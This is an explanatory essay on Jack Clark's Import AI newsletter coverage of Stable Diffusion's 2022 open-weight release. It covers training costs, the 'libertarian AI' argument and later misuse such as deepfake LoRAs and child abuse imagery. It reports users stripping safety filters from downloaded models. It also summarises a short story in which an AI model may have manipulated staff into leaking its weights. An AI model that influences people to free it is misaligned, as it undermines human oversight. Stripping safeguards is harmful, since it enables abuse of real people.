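# Import AI on the open release of Stable Diffusion, August to October 2022

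## What was released in August 2022, and what did Import AI say about it?

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model, a program that produces a picture from a written description. On 22 August 2022 Stability AI, a London start-up, released the model's weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and a suitable computer can run and alter the model. OpenAI and Google had already built image generators but kept the weights private. In the weeks after the release, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, commented on it and its effects in *Import AI*, a weekly newsletter on AI research.

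### From noise to picture

A diffusion model learns to take noise out of pictures. In training, its developers mix random noise into a captioned picture and have a neural network estimate the noise they added. Write $x_0$ for the picture, $\varepsilon$ for the noise and $t$ for how far the mixing has gone. The network receives

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

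where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 (nearly all picture) to almost 0 (nearly all noise) as $t$ grows. Along with $x_t$ the network gets $t$ and the caption $c$, and it returns an estimate $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$. Training nudges the weights $\theta$, picture after picture, so as to shrink the squared error $\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$.

To make a picture, the program starts with random noise and the user's caption. The network estimates the noise, the program subtracts part of that estimate, and these steps repeat dozens of times until a picture emerges. To give the caption more weight, the program also makes an estimate without it and exaggerates the difference between the two estimates.

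A user can also start from an existing picture. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) described how someone on Reddit fed in a clip from Disney's *Aladdin* frame by frame, with the prompt "3D render" and a strength setting of 0.15. At that setting the program adds only a little noise to each frame, so the composition remains while the surface changes.

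Such models follow captions only loosely. Linguists and computer scientists tested OpenAI's DALL-E 2, also a diffusion model, on ordinary points of grammar. Clark (2022) reported some of its failures in *Import AI 308*. For example, when asked for a man chasing a dog, the model mostly drew a dog chasing a man.

Stable Diffusion can run on a home computer because it denoises a compressed version of the picture. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, takes 786,432 numbers. A second network compresses these to 16,384, the denoising is done on this smaller set, and a decoder expands the result to full size. This technique is called latent diffusion.

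Willison wrote that the finished file was about 4.2 gigabytes and that the selected part of the training set held roughly 600 million pictures. That is about seven bytes per picture, enough to store a seven-letter word, so the file cannot be an archive of the pictures. According to Willison, each picture contributed a few small changes to numbers across the whole network.

### A file instead of a service

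DALL-E 2 ran on OpenAI's servers. Users sent their prompts to the company, whose software could refuse a prompt, inspect the picture before sending it back, keep a record and close the user's account. Developers often sell this kind of access through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model without receiving a copy of it. Andrew Ng's letter *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI* (2022) noted that people reached DALL-E through an API or a web page, whereas they could download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own hardware.

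Once users have the model file on their own machines, their requests don't go through the developer. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* said the model needed under 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, which good gaming cards of the time had, and took a few seconds to make a picture. People without such a card could rent one. For example, in *Episode #193*, a host of the podcast Practical AI loaded the model in an online notebook with a standard software library.

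Anyone with a copy of the model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples so that it produces something new, and can remove any safeguards that came with the code. Stability AI included a filter that blocked offensive images, but CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, reported that users quickly built and shared versions without it. Stability AI could publish a better filter but could not make anyone install it, whereas OpenAI could tighten DALL-E 2's filter for every user overnight.

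The same freedom let other developers build on the model without asking permission. Within a week of the release, Willison listed a Photoshop plug-in, a free graphical interface and instructions for running the model on Apple laptops. In October, Clark (2022) guessed in *Import AI 304* that Stable Diffusion was behind "probably 90%" of the recent activity in AI art. Clark gave no data for the figure, so it is best read as an impression of how much the model dominated the field.

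### Release practice before August 2022

OpenAI had set the best-known precedent for caution in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. It published a small version and announced that it was holding back the full one for fear of misuse. It released larger versions over the next nine months, ending in November with the largest, which had 1.5 billion weights. In a staged release like this, a developer gives access in steps, to more people or in larger versions, and watches the effects along the way.

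On the day of the first announcement, Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, and his colleagues Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage explained the decision in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up…*. Brundage granted that researchers had withheld models and code before. The difference was that OpenAI publicly gave misuse as its reason and hoped to establish a norm among AI laboratories. Clark compared the company to a lawn-mower manufacturer that opens its press campaign by admitting that the mower leaks a little oil. OpenAI was betting that reporters wanted to cover the risks of AI and would do it better if a developer gave them an example. Brundage also pointed out that a system is easy to copy once someone has trained it, which matters for every later release.

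By 2022 the leading companies were similarly cautious with image generators, and neither Google nor OpenAI had released the weights of its newest one. Google's researchers described Imagen in May of that year but released neither the model nor a public demo. OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a growing list of users, with filters that, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), blocked images of public figures and content the company judged too toxic. Clark, in *Import AI 300*, also complained of "prompt-busting bias interventions". The phrase probably refers to a change OpenAI made that July, which varied the race and gender of people in pictures when the prompt didn't specify them.

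### Two steps in twelve days

Stability AI also released its model in stages, though much faster. On 10 August it announced access for about 1,000 researchers, the technology news site ActuIA reported. More than 10,000 testers had already used the model through the chat service Discord, making 1.7 million pictures a day by Stability AI's count. The researchers' licence allowed only research use and forbade recipients to pass on the weights without consent. Its text is preserved in the code change that replaced it, Rombach and Esser's *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (2022). On 22 August Stability AI released the weights to the public under the new licence, which permits free copying and commercial use but prohibits a list of specific uses.

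The twelve-day interval was short compared with GPT-2's nine months, and it left outside researchers little time to study the model and publish anything before its public release. Stability AI wrote that the testers' output had given it "numerous insights" for the public release, but did not name any in its announcement.

Most of the people who designed the model worked outside Stability AI. Patrick Esser of Runway, a company that makes creative software, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the project. It built on the latent diffusion method that they and their colleagues had presented at a computer-vision conference earlier that year. Two open research groups, EleutherAI and LAION, supported the project along with Stability AI's own team, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, distributed the weights. Stability AI supplied the computers. Clark relayed in *Import AI 301* that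 its head, the former hedge fund manager Emad Mostaque, had personally paid for the training, which cost less than $600,000.

The training pictures came from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion image-and-caption pairs that LAION had gathered from the web. Many of the images were under copyright. Willison found the ethics of this very hard and pointed out that the artists had never consented. The team used an automatically selected subset, LAION-Aesthetics, for the core of the training. Early testers of Stable Diffusion rated pictures for beauty, a model was trained on their ratings to score other pictures, and the team kept those that scored well.

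Stability AI trained the model over about a month on a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia A100 processors. Clark noted the cluster's size because very few laboratories had even a thousand such chips, and it put a little-known start-up among the best-equipped developers in the world. However, the model card, a fact sheet released with the weights, lists only 256 of the processors for the training run. Other teams also used the cluster. In September, Clark (2022) reported in *Import AI 303* that independent researchers had trained a large image classifier on it, which they also gave away.

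### Import AI and its author

Clark came to AI from journalism, and by Clark's own account covered distributed computer systems at The Register, then neural networks at Bloomberg, before joining OpenAI and later Anthropic. *Import AI* was a spare-time project throughout. The OECD's speaker biography, *Jack Clark*, from about the time of the release, puts its readership at more than 25,000, and a later biography on Clark's own site puts it at 70,000. The newsletter's stated purpose is to explain a fast-moving technical field to people outside it. In the GPT-2 interview, Clark had said that congressional staff kept asking for this kind of reading.

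Anthropic kept its models' weights private. *Import AI 307* named it and OpenAI as examples of the "proprietary labs" that held most of the language models trained with human feedback (Clark, 2022). Clark, the newsletter's author, had helped to run the best-known staged release and had a stake in Anthropic when Stable Diffusion came out. This background is relevant to weighing his commentary, but it does not explain why he held any particular view.

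An issue of the newsletter collects several short items on new papers and company news, most with a paragraph on why the item matters, and ends with a piece of science fiction. Clark's remarks on Stable Diffusion are therefore brief and written soon after the events, and no single issue develops them into a full argument. In the story in Clark's *Import AI 302* (2022), an employee of a secretive AI company smuggles out a model's weights on a USB stick, and Clark listed Stable Diffusion among the story's inspirations. *Import AI 305* (2022) and *Import AI 306* (2022), which cover two weeks in the middle of October, do not mention the model.

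| Issue | Date in 2022 | Matter on Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 300 | 22 August | Release to researchers, with a public one expected soon |
| Issue 301 | 6 September | Public release, training cost and licence |
| Issue 302 | 12 September | Named only as an inspiration for the short story |
| Issue 303 | 19 September | An aside on users' anger at filters; the classifier from the same cluster |
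| Issue 304 | 3 October | A congresswoman's letter calling the release unsafe; cost comparison with language models |
| Issue 305 | 11 October | None, though one item concerns deepfakes |
| Issue 306 | 17 October | None |
| Issue 307 | 25 October | Stability AI's $101 million funding round |
| Issue 308 | 31 October | None; the image item concerns DALL-E 2 |

Issue 300 went out on the day of the public release, but Clark described that release as still to come. The issue discusses the researchers' version, which about a thousand people could download if they promised not to share it. Clark saw this release as a natural result of other companies' restrictions and an instance of what the newsletter calls "libertarian AI". Clark also gave a reason to welcome it, which is close to the case for staged release: wider access would produce better evidence about the opportunities and risks of spreading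 such models.

Two weeks later, with the weights public, Clark focused on control. Companies had added safety systems to their proprietary products, but people could now use a free model without them. Clark expected this to have "big implications" for product safety.

In issue 301, Clark introduced Stable Diffusion as a "large-scale image classification and generation model". This was partly wrong, because the model Stability AI had released generates pictures from descriptions and does not label existing pictures, as a classifier does. The classifier trained on the same cluster was a separate model that appeared later.

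Clark also wrote that Stable Diffusion had gone "genuinely open source". By the usual definition, an open-source licence may not restrict what people use the software for. Stable Diffusion's licence, Rombach and Esser's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), is modelled partly on permissive open-source licences but adds restrictions on use, so "open-weight" is more accurate. Clark's wording varied, from "semi-open" in the headline of issue 300 to "open access" by issue 307.

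## Why did Clark expect restrictions to produce unrestricted models?

In issue 300, Clark wrote that attempts to restrict how people use a model "tend to incentivize the creation of things without those restrictions", and added that this is broadly what happens in markets. Four weeks later, in issue 303, Clark made the stronger claim that all attempts to filter or censor models lead people to develop models without the filters. Clark called this pattern libertarian AI.

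Clark never set out his reasoning step by step, but the newsletter's short items suggest roughly the following argument. A developer restricts a model, perhaps by filtering prompts or refusing to release the weights. Some people who want to use the model resent the restriction. One of them, or someone who wants them as customers, can afford to train a comparable model and releases it without the restriction. After that, the restriction affects only people who choose to keep using the first model.

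Clark gives a different motive for building the substitute in each issue. In issue 300, a rival builds it to serve unhappy customers, whatever the rival thinks of filters. In issue 303, people leave a model unfiltered as a protest. A rival will drop only the restrictions that lose it customers, whereas a protester objects to the filter itself. Stability AI behaved more like the rival, since its filter and licence kept some restrictions. The phrase "models with fewer restrictions", from Clark's subheading in issue 300, therefore describes the release better than "unrestricted" would.

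### Safety or censorship

Clark's example in issue 303 was ERNIE-ViLG, an image generator built by the Chinese search company Baidu. According to an MIT Technology Review report that Clark relayed, its controls made it hard to produce pictures of the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square. Clark pointed out that the Chinese government probably sees these controls as a safety measure, because the Communist Party believes terms like "Tiananmen Square" threaten the country's stability, though most Western readers would call them censorship. Western products used similar controls to block things like the Ku Klux Klan or conspiracy theories about 9/11.

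Whether someone calls a filter safety or censorship therefore depends partly on whether they agree with the list and trust whoever wrote it. Almost any list will strike some users as political, so resentment is hard to avoid. This doesn't make the two lists morally equal, since a reader can think it right to block Klan propaganda and wrong to hide a massacre. Clark's prediction requires only that some people object and can act on their objections. Clark didn't conclude that filters are a mistake, but found it "maddening" that some constraint seems necessary and will still anger people. Clark left open how anyone can make models safe if users respond by building lightly filtered ones.

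Clark made an exception for China, where a counter-response was less likely because the Party cracks down on people who search for forbidden terms. Clark still imagined that a few disgruntled people there were considering "pirate ship projects". The argument therefore applies only where building the substitute isn't too dangerous for the builder, a condition Clark mentioned only in passing. The exception concerns unfiltered models and doesn't imply that Chinese developers would keep their weights private. Clark had reported in issue 300 that Tsinghua University was already offering the weights of GLM-130B, a language model, to applicants who promised not to undermine China's "national security and national unity".

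### The price of a substitute

Resentful users can produce an unrestricted model only if one of them can pay for it. In issue 301, Clark found it remarkable that Stable Diffusion cost under $600,000, because it meant a motivated and wealthy individual could spend less than a million dollars to bring some researchers together and train a model that almost everyone could use.

The figure is less firm than it looks. Clark, in *Import AI 328*, later put the original price at around $300,000. Both numbers came from Stability AI's head, and Clark did not explain the difference. The model card on Hugging Face allows a rough check, since it lists 150,000 hours of work by A100 processors, rented from Amazon:

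$$\frac{\$600{,}000}{150{,}000\ \text{h}} = \$4\ \text{per hour}, \qquad \frac{\$300{,}000}{150{,}000\ \text{h}} = \$2\ \text{per hour}.$$

Amazon's list price for an A100 was then about $4 an hour, and large customers paid less. Both figures could therefore describe the same training run, one at list price and one at a discount, though that is a guess. Spread over 256 processors, the hours come to about 24 days, which is close to the month Stability AI mentioned. At these rates, processor rental alone accounts for the whole sum. Salaries, failed experiments, the collection of the training pictures and the earlier research all cost extra, so the low price for the wealthy individual in issue 301 depended on other people's work.

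The cost of training then fell sixfold or twelvefold in under a year, depending on which original figure is right. Mosaic, a start-up that sold software for efficient training, trained a comparable image model for $160,000 a few months after the release and for under $50,000 by May 2023. Clark explained that part of the saving came from doing some of the arithmetic at lower precision. Mosaic also saved memory by waiting until near the end of training to start keeping a running average of the weights. Clark advised policymakers to remember that once a model exists, people rapidly find ways to shrink it and train it more cheaply.

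In issue 304, Clark also reported Mosaic's estimate that matching GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would cost about $450,000, while the original had cost millions. Mosaic's version had 30 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. It relied on a finding from DeepMind's Chinchilla project that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

The same recipe shows how the cost grows. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token (a word or piece of a word). With $N$ weights and $D$ tokens the computation is $C \approx 6ND$. The Chinchilla recipe uses about 20 tokens per weight, so $D \approx 20N$ and

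$$C \approx 120N^2.$$

Going from 30 to 70 billion weights should multiply the cost of training by $(70/30)^2 \approx 5.4$. Mosaic charged $2.5 million for 70 billion, 5.6 times its price for 30 billion. So a copy of an older model soon becomes affordable, while the cost of matching a much larger new one grows with the square of its size. Mosaic had a reason to advertise low prices because it was selling training, and Clark noted that the prices depended partly on engineering in Mosaic's own cloud.

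Clark compared the two prices. He reasoned that if a GPT-3-style model cost about as much as Stable Diffusion, open language models should soon spread as open image models had.

### What one developer's caution buys

Clark's reasoning implies, though he did not put it in these words, that releasing a model in stages limits access only until another developer makes a comparable model freely available. OpenAI could keep its filters on DALL-E 2 for as long as it liked, but from August 2022 people with a good graphics card could run Stable Diffusion instead.

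If $n$ developers could build a comparable model, and each independently has a probability $p$ of releasing one in a given year, the chance that none of them does is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.1$, that chance is 59% for five developers and 12% for twenty. These numbers are only illustrative, but cheaper training raises $n$, which makes a release more likely even if no developer becomes more willing to release a model.

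Clark goes further, claiming that a restriction itself encourages others to release, which also raises $p$. If so, a developer that estimates the delay from its rivals' existing plans will overestimate it. Cheap training is good evidence that substitutes will come anyway, but showing that restrictions help cause them requires cases in which somebody built or released a model because of a restriction.

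### Was Stable Diffusion a reaction?

Clark thought Stable Diffusion was a response to restrictions on other models, but the dates only partly support this. The latent diffusion paper went online in December 2021, four months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 and five before Google described Imagen, so the method can't have been a response to either. OpenAI had also withheld the weights of the first DALL-E, in January 2021, which could support Clark's view. The restrictions of 2022 could still have influenced the decisions to pay for a large training run and to publish the result.

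Both decisions have other explanations. The method came out of academic research, where people commonly publish code and weights, and the project's partners already worked openly. They might well have released the model even if DALL-E 2 had had no filters.

Money is another explanation. In issue 307 Clark reported that Stability AI had raised $101 million in a round led by Coatue, Lightspeed Venture Partners and O'Shaughnessy Ventures, about 170 times the higher estimate of Stable Diffusion's training cost. By the company's count, more than 200,000 developers had downloaded and licensed the model. Clark described the plan as spreading the weights and then selling services on top of them, and remarked that this was a lot of capital for a company "commoditizing itself". But a newcomer with few paying customers loses little by giving away what its rivals charge for, and it gains users and attention.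 Stability AI announced the round two months after the release, so the money didn't pay for the original model, but the hope of raising it may have encouraged the release.

This is consistent with the market version of Clark's argument, since OpenAI and Google had left a gap by keeping their weights private and Stability AI filled it. But it counts against the protest version, and against the word "all" in issue 303, because profit and academic habit can produce an open model even when nobody resents a filter. Clark had predicted in issue 304, three weeks before the funding news, that capital would flow into both open and controlled approaches as the stakes rose.

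Clark later described another way for a capability to spread. In 2024 Microsoft presented VALL-E 2, which imitates a voice from three seconds of audio, and said it had no plans to release it. In *Import AI 377*, Clark expected someone to use the capability soon anyway, because showing that something can be done is sometimes enough to make it spread. DALL-E 2 was both a demonstration and a restricted product, so it is unclear from this one case whether the demonstration or the restrictions did more to encourage Stable Diffusion. If demonstrations are enough, a developer won't slow its imitators by relaxing its filters, and would have to keep quiet about its results instead.

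GPT-2 is a better test, because OpenAI presented its decision to withhold the model as the news. Five years later, in *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) judged that the slow release had "spurred a greater interest" in building and openly releasing similar systems. Clark named CTRL from Salesforce, OpenGPT-2 and Grover, and suspected that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had published the model, because fewer people would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong.

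This is the closest thing to direct support for libertarian AI, and it comes from someone who had helped to make the decision and had little reason to make it look good. It remains a suspicion about what would have happened otherwise. At least one of the examples, Grover, had another purpose, which was to study and detect machine-written fake news. Fewer replications would also not have meant less access, because publishing GPT-2 in February 2019 would have given everyone the full model at once. The replications did have a lasting effect, though, because more teams learned how to train such models.

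Clark also gave a simpler argument, that holding GPT-2 back could not have worked for long because training it was becoming so much cheaper. Training cost about $50,000 in 2019 by a public estimate, and about $250 in 2024 by Clark's rough calculation. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the figure at around $20. Even Clark's more cautious estimate is a 200-fold drop in five years, and Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper at that rate.

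### Language models follow

Clark predicted in October 2022 that open language models would spread next. They did within about five months, though not in a way he had described.

CarperAI, a research collective whose partners included Stability AI, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, planned to release a language model trained with human feedback. In this method, people's judgements of the model's answers steer its training. In issue 307 Clark expected this to be by far the most capable language model on the open internet. Clark welcomed it for researchers' sake but compared such models to a machine gun beside a pistol, because their potential for misuse would grow with their ability.

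In February 2023 Facebook announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and sent the weights to people who filled in a form. By early March copies were circulating on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Clark called this a "lab leak" for AI in *Import AI 320*. In the previous issue Clark had offered to bet $100 that the weights would leak within six months, but they leaked before that issue was published, and Clark added a note saying so. Soon afterwards people were running two of the smaller LLaMA models on an Apple laptop, which Clark described as basically "game over" for control by regulation.

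CarperAI's researchers did produce a chatbot trained with human feedback, StableVicuna, which Stability AI published in April 2023, but they built it on LLaMA. Clark had guessed in March that someone would turn LLaMA into a copy of ChatGPT within a couple of months.

LLaMA doesn't fit the original argument neatly. Facebook, a very large company, trained the model, and whoever leaked it broke the access rule without having to build a substitute. Clark explained Facebook's part as an attempt to stand out by being more open than its rivals, and called the result a kind of "race to the bottom", though not necessarily a bad thing. The protest motive is clearer in a case from February 2023, when Andrew Torba, the head of the right-wing social network Gab, urged Christians to build their own language models and proposed one with no "hate speech" filters. Clark saw this as a logical outcome of companies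 filtering too much, but Gab had only an idea for a model at that point.

Since then open-weight models have stayed close behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached an open model's score on a combined index. The research group Epoch AI lists similar estimates in *Open-weight models*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the British government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examine the gap in hacking ability.

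| Estimate by | What it compares | Period | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking ability | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking ability | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
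| Raschka | General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

OpenAI released GPT-2 over nine months. On most of these estimates, a free model would catch up before a developer could finish a release that long today. The estimates start from a closed model's public release, and as Raschka noted, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

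Falling prices can't explain gaps this short. Clark's GPT-2 figures imply that the cost of a fixed level of ability halves about every eight months. At that pace, someone with a budget $B$ can afford a model that originally cost $C$ after

$$t = 8\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{C}{B}\right)\ \text{months}.$$

For a model that cost $100 million and a backer with $600,000, that comes to almost five years. A lag of three to seven months requires companies that can spend heavily on new models and are willing to give the weights away. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model of January 2026, took $5.8\times10^{24}$ operations, more than fifty times what the formula above gives for Mosaic's GPT-3-quality model. Image models have also become more expensive, and Stability AI's third version of Stable Diffusion cost around $10 million to train. How long caution can delay unrestricted models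 now depends less on the wealthy individual of issue 301 than on a fairly small number of companies, any of which could change its policy.

Many of those companies are Chinese. The timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) begins with LLaMA, and all four of its entries for 2026 come from two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot. These releases don't contradict Clark's exception, because he doubted that people in China would defy the state's filters, and established companies can publish their weights without doing that. They may still leave out restrictions that Western companies apply. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported an evaluation in which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. Z.ai may not have meant this as a protest, and may just have put less work into refusals.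 Whatever the reason, a user who wants help that a Western model refuses can download GLM-5.2.

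## What misuse did the newsletter foresee, and what happened?

Clark wrote a good deal in 2022 about how image models would spread, but very little about what people would do to each other with them. In issue 300, Clark welcomed the evidence a release would provide about risks, but did not name any of those risks. In issue 301, Clark wrote that Stable Diffusion "openly laughs" at the "PR-friendly control systems" on proprietary products. Clark was right that people would get around those controls, but did not mention who might be hurt. The only mention of sexual images of children in that issue is in a list of some of the uses the licence forbids, alongside violence and medical advice.

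Clark's own worry, in issue 304, was broader. Facebook had just presented Make-A-Video, which produces short videos from written descriptions. Clark expected people to start generating their own realities in text, video and music, and to lose "any sense of a shared reality". His worry was about generative models in general, since Facebook had not released Make-A-Video's weights. It is hard to test because he didn't say how anyone could tell that this had happened.

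The short story in issue 302, "We All Must Live", concerns a different danger, a model that may have influenced people into leaking it. The narrator helps run a secretive company's most powerful model in San Francisco in 2027. During a personal crisis she confides in the model and starts dreaming that it is a prisoner. Some of her colleagues have had similar conversations and dreams, and they help her carry the weights out on a USB key. She gives the key to Steven, a man who lives in a tent near the office, and afterwards can't tell whether the decision was hers or the model's.

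Clark named Stable Diffusion, libertarian AI and worries about AI persuasion as inspirations for the story. The open image models in it are harmless. Steven uses one to picture himself as a Renaissance king. The danger comes from the far more capable model that the company had tried to keep locked up.

### Bias in the pictures

In November 2022, Clark turned to a more ordinary harm, stereotyping, in *Import AI 309*. For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), researchers from four universities gave image generators, including Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, simple prompts that mentioned a trait, an occupation or an object. The pictures contained stereotypes whether or not the prompts specified a social group. Explicitly asking for a picture that went against the stereotype did not solve the problem, and neither did OpenAI's practice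 of adding demographic terms to users' prompts.

In some cases the researchers found "near-total stereotype amplification", meaning that the pictures were far more uniform than society is. Clark thought the models were more biased than their training data because a network of limited size learns "shorthand caricatures" of that data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) tested this by comparing the share of men and women in Stable Diffusion's pictures with the share in LAION's. The model looked more biased at first, but LAION's captions often state a person's gender and the test prompts did not. Most of the difference disappeared once the study allowed for this. The stereotypes are real, but Clark's explanation accounts for less of them than he thought.

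Clark saw "no easy way out" and expected endless political battles over which biases a model should display. He also predicted that companies would adjust a single model to suit each market. Like Stable Diffusion, DALL-E was also biased, despite OpenAI's controls, so bias is weak evidence against releasing weights specifically.

### Adding a face the model didn't know

Sexual images of real people turned out to be a much more concrete harm. People had made them with Photoshop and face-swapping programs long before 2022. But *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes the open diffusion models of 2021 and 2022 as a "significant step-change", because people without technical skills could misuse them.

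Fine-tuning lets users add what the original model lacked. A general image model may have learned a film star's face from thousands of pictures, but it can't draw a private person who wasn't in its training pictures. A user can train a copy of the model on photographs of that person so that it can. The developer can't prevent this by choosing the original training pictures more carefully, because the user supplies the new ones.

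A technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made fine-tuning cheap. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If $W$ is a table of weights with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted table is

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. Training then adjusts $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 with $r = 8$, that is 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The correction is a small file, which other people can download and add to their own copy of the model. Hobbyists share LoRAs for drawing styles and costumes, and the same method works for a face.

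Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted such files on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. They found 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity", which users had uploaded between November 2022 and December 2024 and downloaded almost 15 million times. Four in five were LoRAs. Many of the descriptions mentioned as few as 20 training pictures. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

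These figures count tools, not the pictures people made with them. Hawkins and colleagues made no images themselves, for ethical reasons, and nobody can count what people generate at home. It is unclear how many of the variants were meant for sexual images. About 15% were tagged "sexy" and only 77 were tagged "nude", but Civitai bans sexual depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to be discreet.

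To find out which models people were adapting, the researchers labelled 15,349 variants by hand, leaving out those with few downloads. About 96% of the variants that showed identifiable people depicted women. The sample covered Stable Diffusion and Flux, an open-weight model from August 2024. Flux came from Black Forest Labs, which Rombach, Esser and other Stable Diffusion developers had founded.

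| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Variants depicting identifiable people | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Downloads of those variants from Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |

Flux did not exist for the first 21 months of the Civitai record, so most of the celebrity variants from that time were probably built on some version of Stable Diffusion. By the end of 2024, people who wanted to make such pictures no longer depended on Stable Diffusion, as Flux had more of these variants after five months than Stable Diffusion had after two years.

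### Images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed, began monitoring AI-generated ones in early 2023. That year its analysts spent a month studying one dark-web forum. Munoz Aroca (2023) reported that the analysts examined 11,108 AI images and judged 2,978 illegal in Britain, most of them realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs.

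The IWF found 4,586 realistic AI images of child sexual abuse in 2025, about 1% of all the abuse images it recorded that year, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. It found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, according to the news report *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). AI videos increased faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025.

The totals depend partly on where analysts look, so the 2023 figure, which comes from one forum, isn't comparable with the later ones. The totals also exclude material that people keep on their own computers or exchange over encrypted networks. Reports from children don't depend on where analysts look, and they have also risen. By October 2026, Report Remove, an IWF service through which British children report sexual images of themselves, had received more reports of faked or altered images that year than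 in all of 2025.

The IWF's totals don't show which models people used. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open models offenders' "tool of choice" because they run on a private computer without moderation. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 fine-tuned models, including some that reproduced known victims' likenesses. The IWF's 2023 report found an "overwhelming" preference among offenders for one open-source generator, TechInformed reported, but did not name it. An investigation published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund names Stable Diffusion and Flux.

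Together, these sources make it likely that Stable Diffusion was important in the early years, but they aren't enough to determine its share. It can't directly explain the increase in videos, because it makes only still pictures.

Stable Diffusion's training data provides a more direct link. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel, the chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with databases of known abuse images, then used similarity searches and classifiers to find more candidates. The researchers did not look at the images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could.

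The technology news site 404 Media reported that Thiel found 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. That is about one suspected image for every 1.8 million pictures in LAION-5B. Stable Diffusion's developers trained the model on parts of that collection. It is uncertain how much these few images affected what the model can produce, though the Stanford group thought they probably had some influence (Fortune, 2023). Removing them would not have been enough to prevent the model from producing such images, because a model can combine what it has learned separately about children and about adult nudity.

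LAION withdrew the collection and put it back online the following year with thousands of links removed, as 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) described. This helped developers who trained new models on it, but it could not change the copies of Stable Diffusion that people already had.

### The filtered successor

Stability AI had already tried training on cleaner data before Thiel's study. In November 2022, three months after the first public release, it published Stable Diffusion 2, having filtered sexual pictures out of the training set much more strictly. Mostaque told users that an open model could not include both children and sexual content.

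The filter had also discarded a lot of harmless pictures of people, and many users complained that the new model drew bodies badly. The model also responded less well to the names of artists and celebrities, mainly because Stability AI had replaced the part that interprets prompts. Two weeks later the company released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a looser filter.

Filtering the training data works better than adding a filter to the finished program. Users can remove a filter that comes with downloadable code, but they have to train the model themselves to add something it never learned. In 2023, TechInformed reported that IWF researchers had seen dark-web users complain that the latest version of Stable Diffusion was harder to misuse, which is some evidence that this extra work mattered.

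But the older versions were still available. Thiel found that Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in October 2022, remained the most popular model for explicit images because users disliked the filtered models. Thiel urged websites to stop offering it. About a year later, Hugging Face still recorded more than 3 million downloads of that version a month, though people use it for many other things.

This fits part of what Clark said about restrictions. Users who disliked the new filter looked for a model without it, but they didn't have to build one because Stability AI had already given one away. A developer that releases weights therefore has to filter before the first release, because any safer version released later will compete with the original.

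### Would closed models have prevented this?

People misuse closed services too. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes. Grok's image generator runs on servers at xAI, Elon Musk's company, so keeping a model on a company's own servers does not prevent misuse if its safeguards are weak. A popular app can also reach people who would never install a model themselves.

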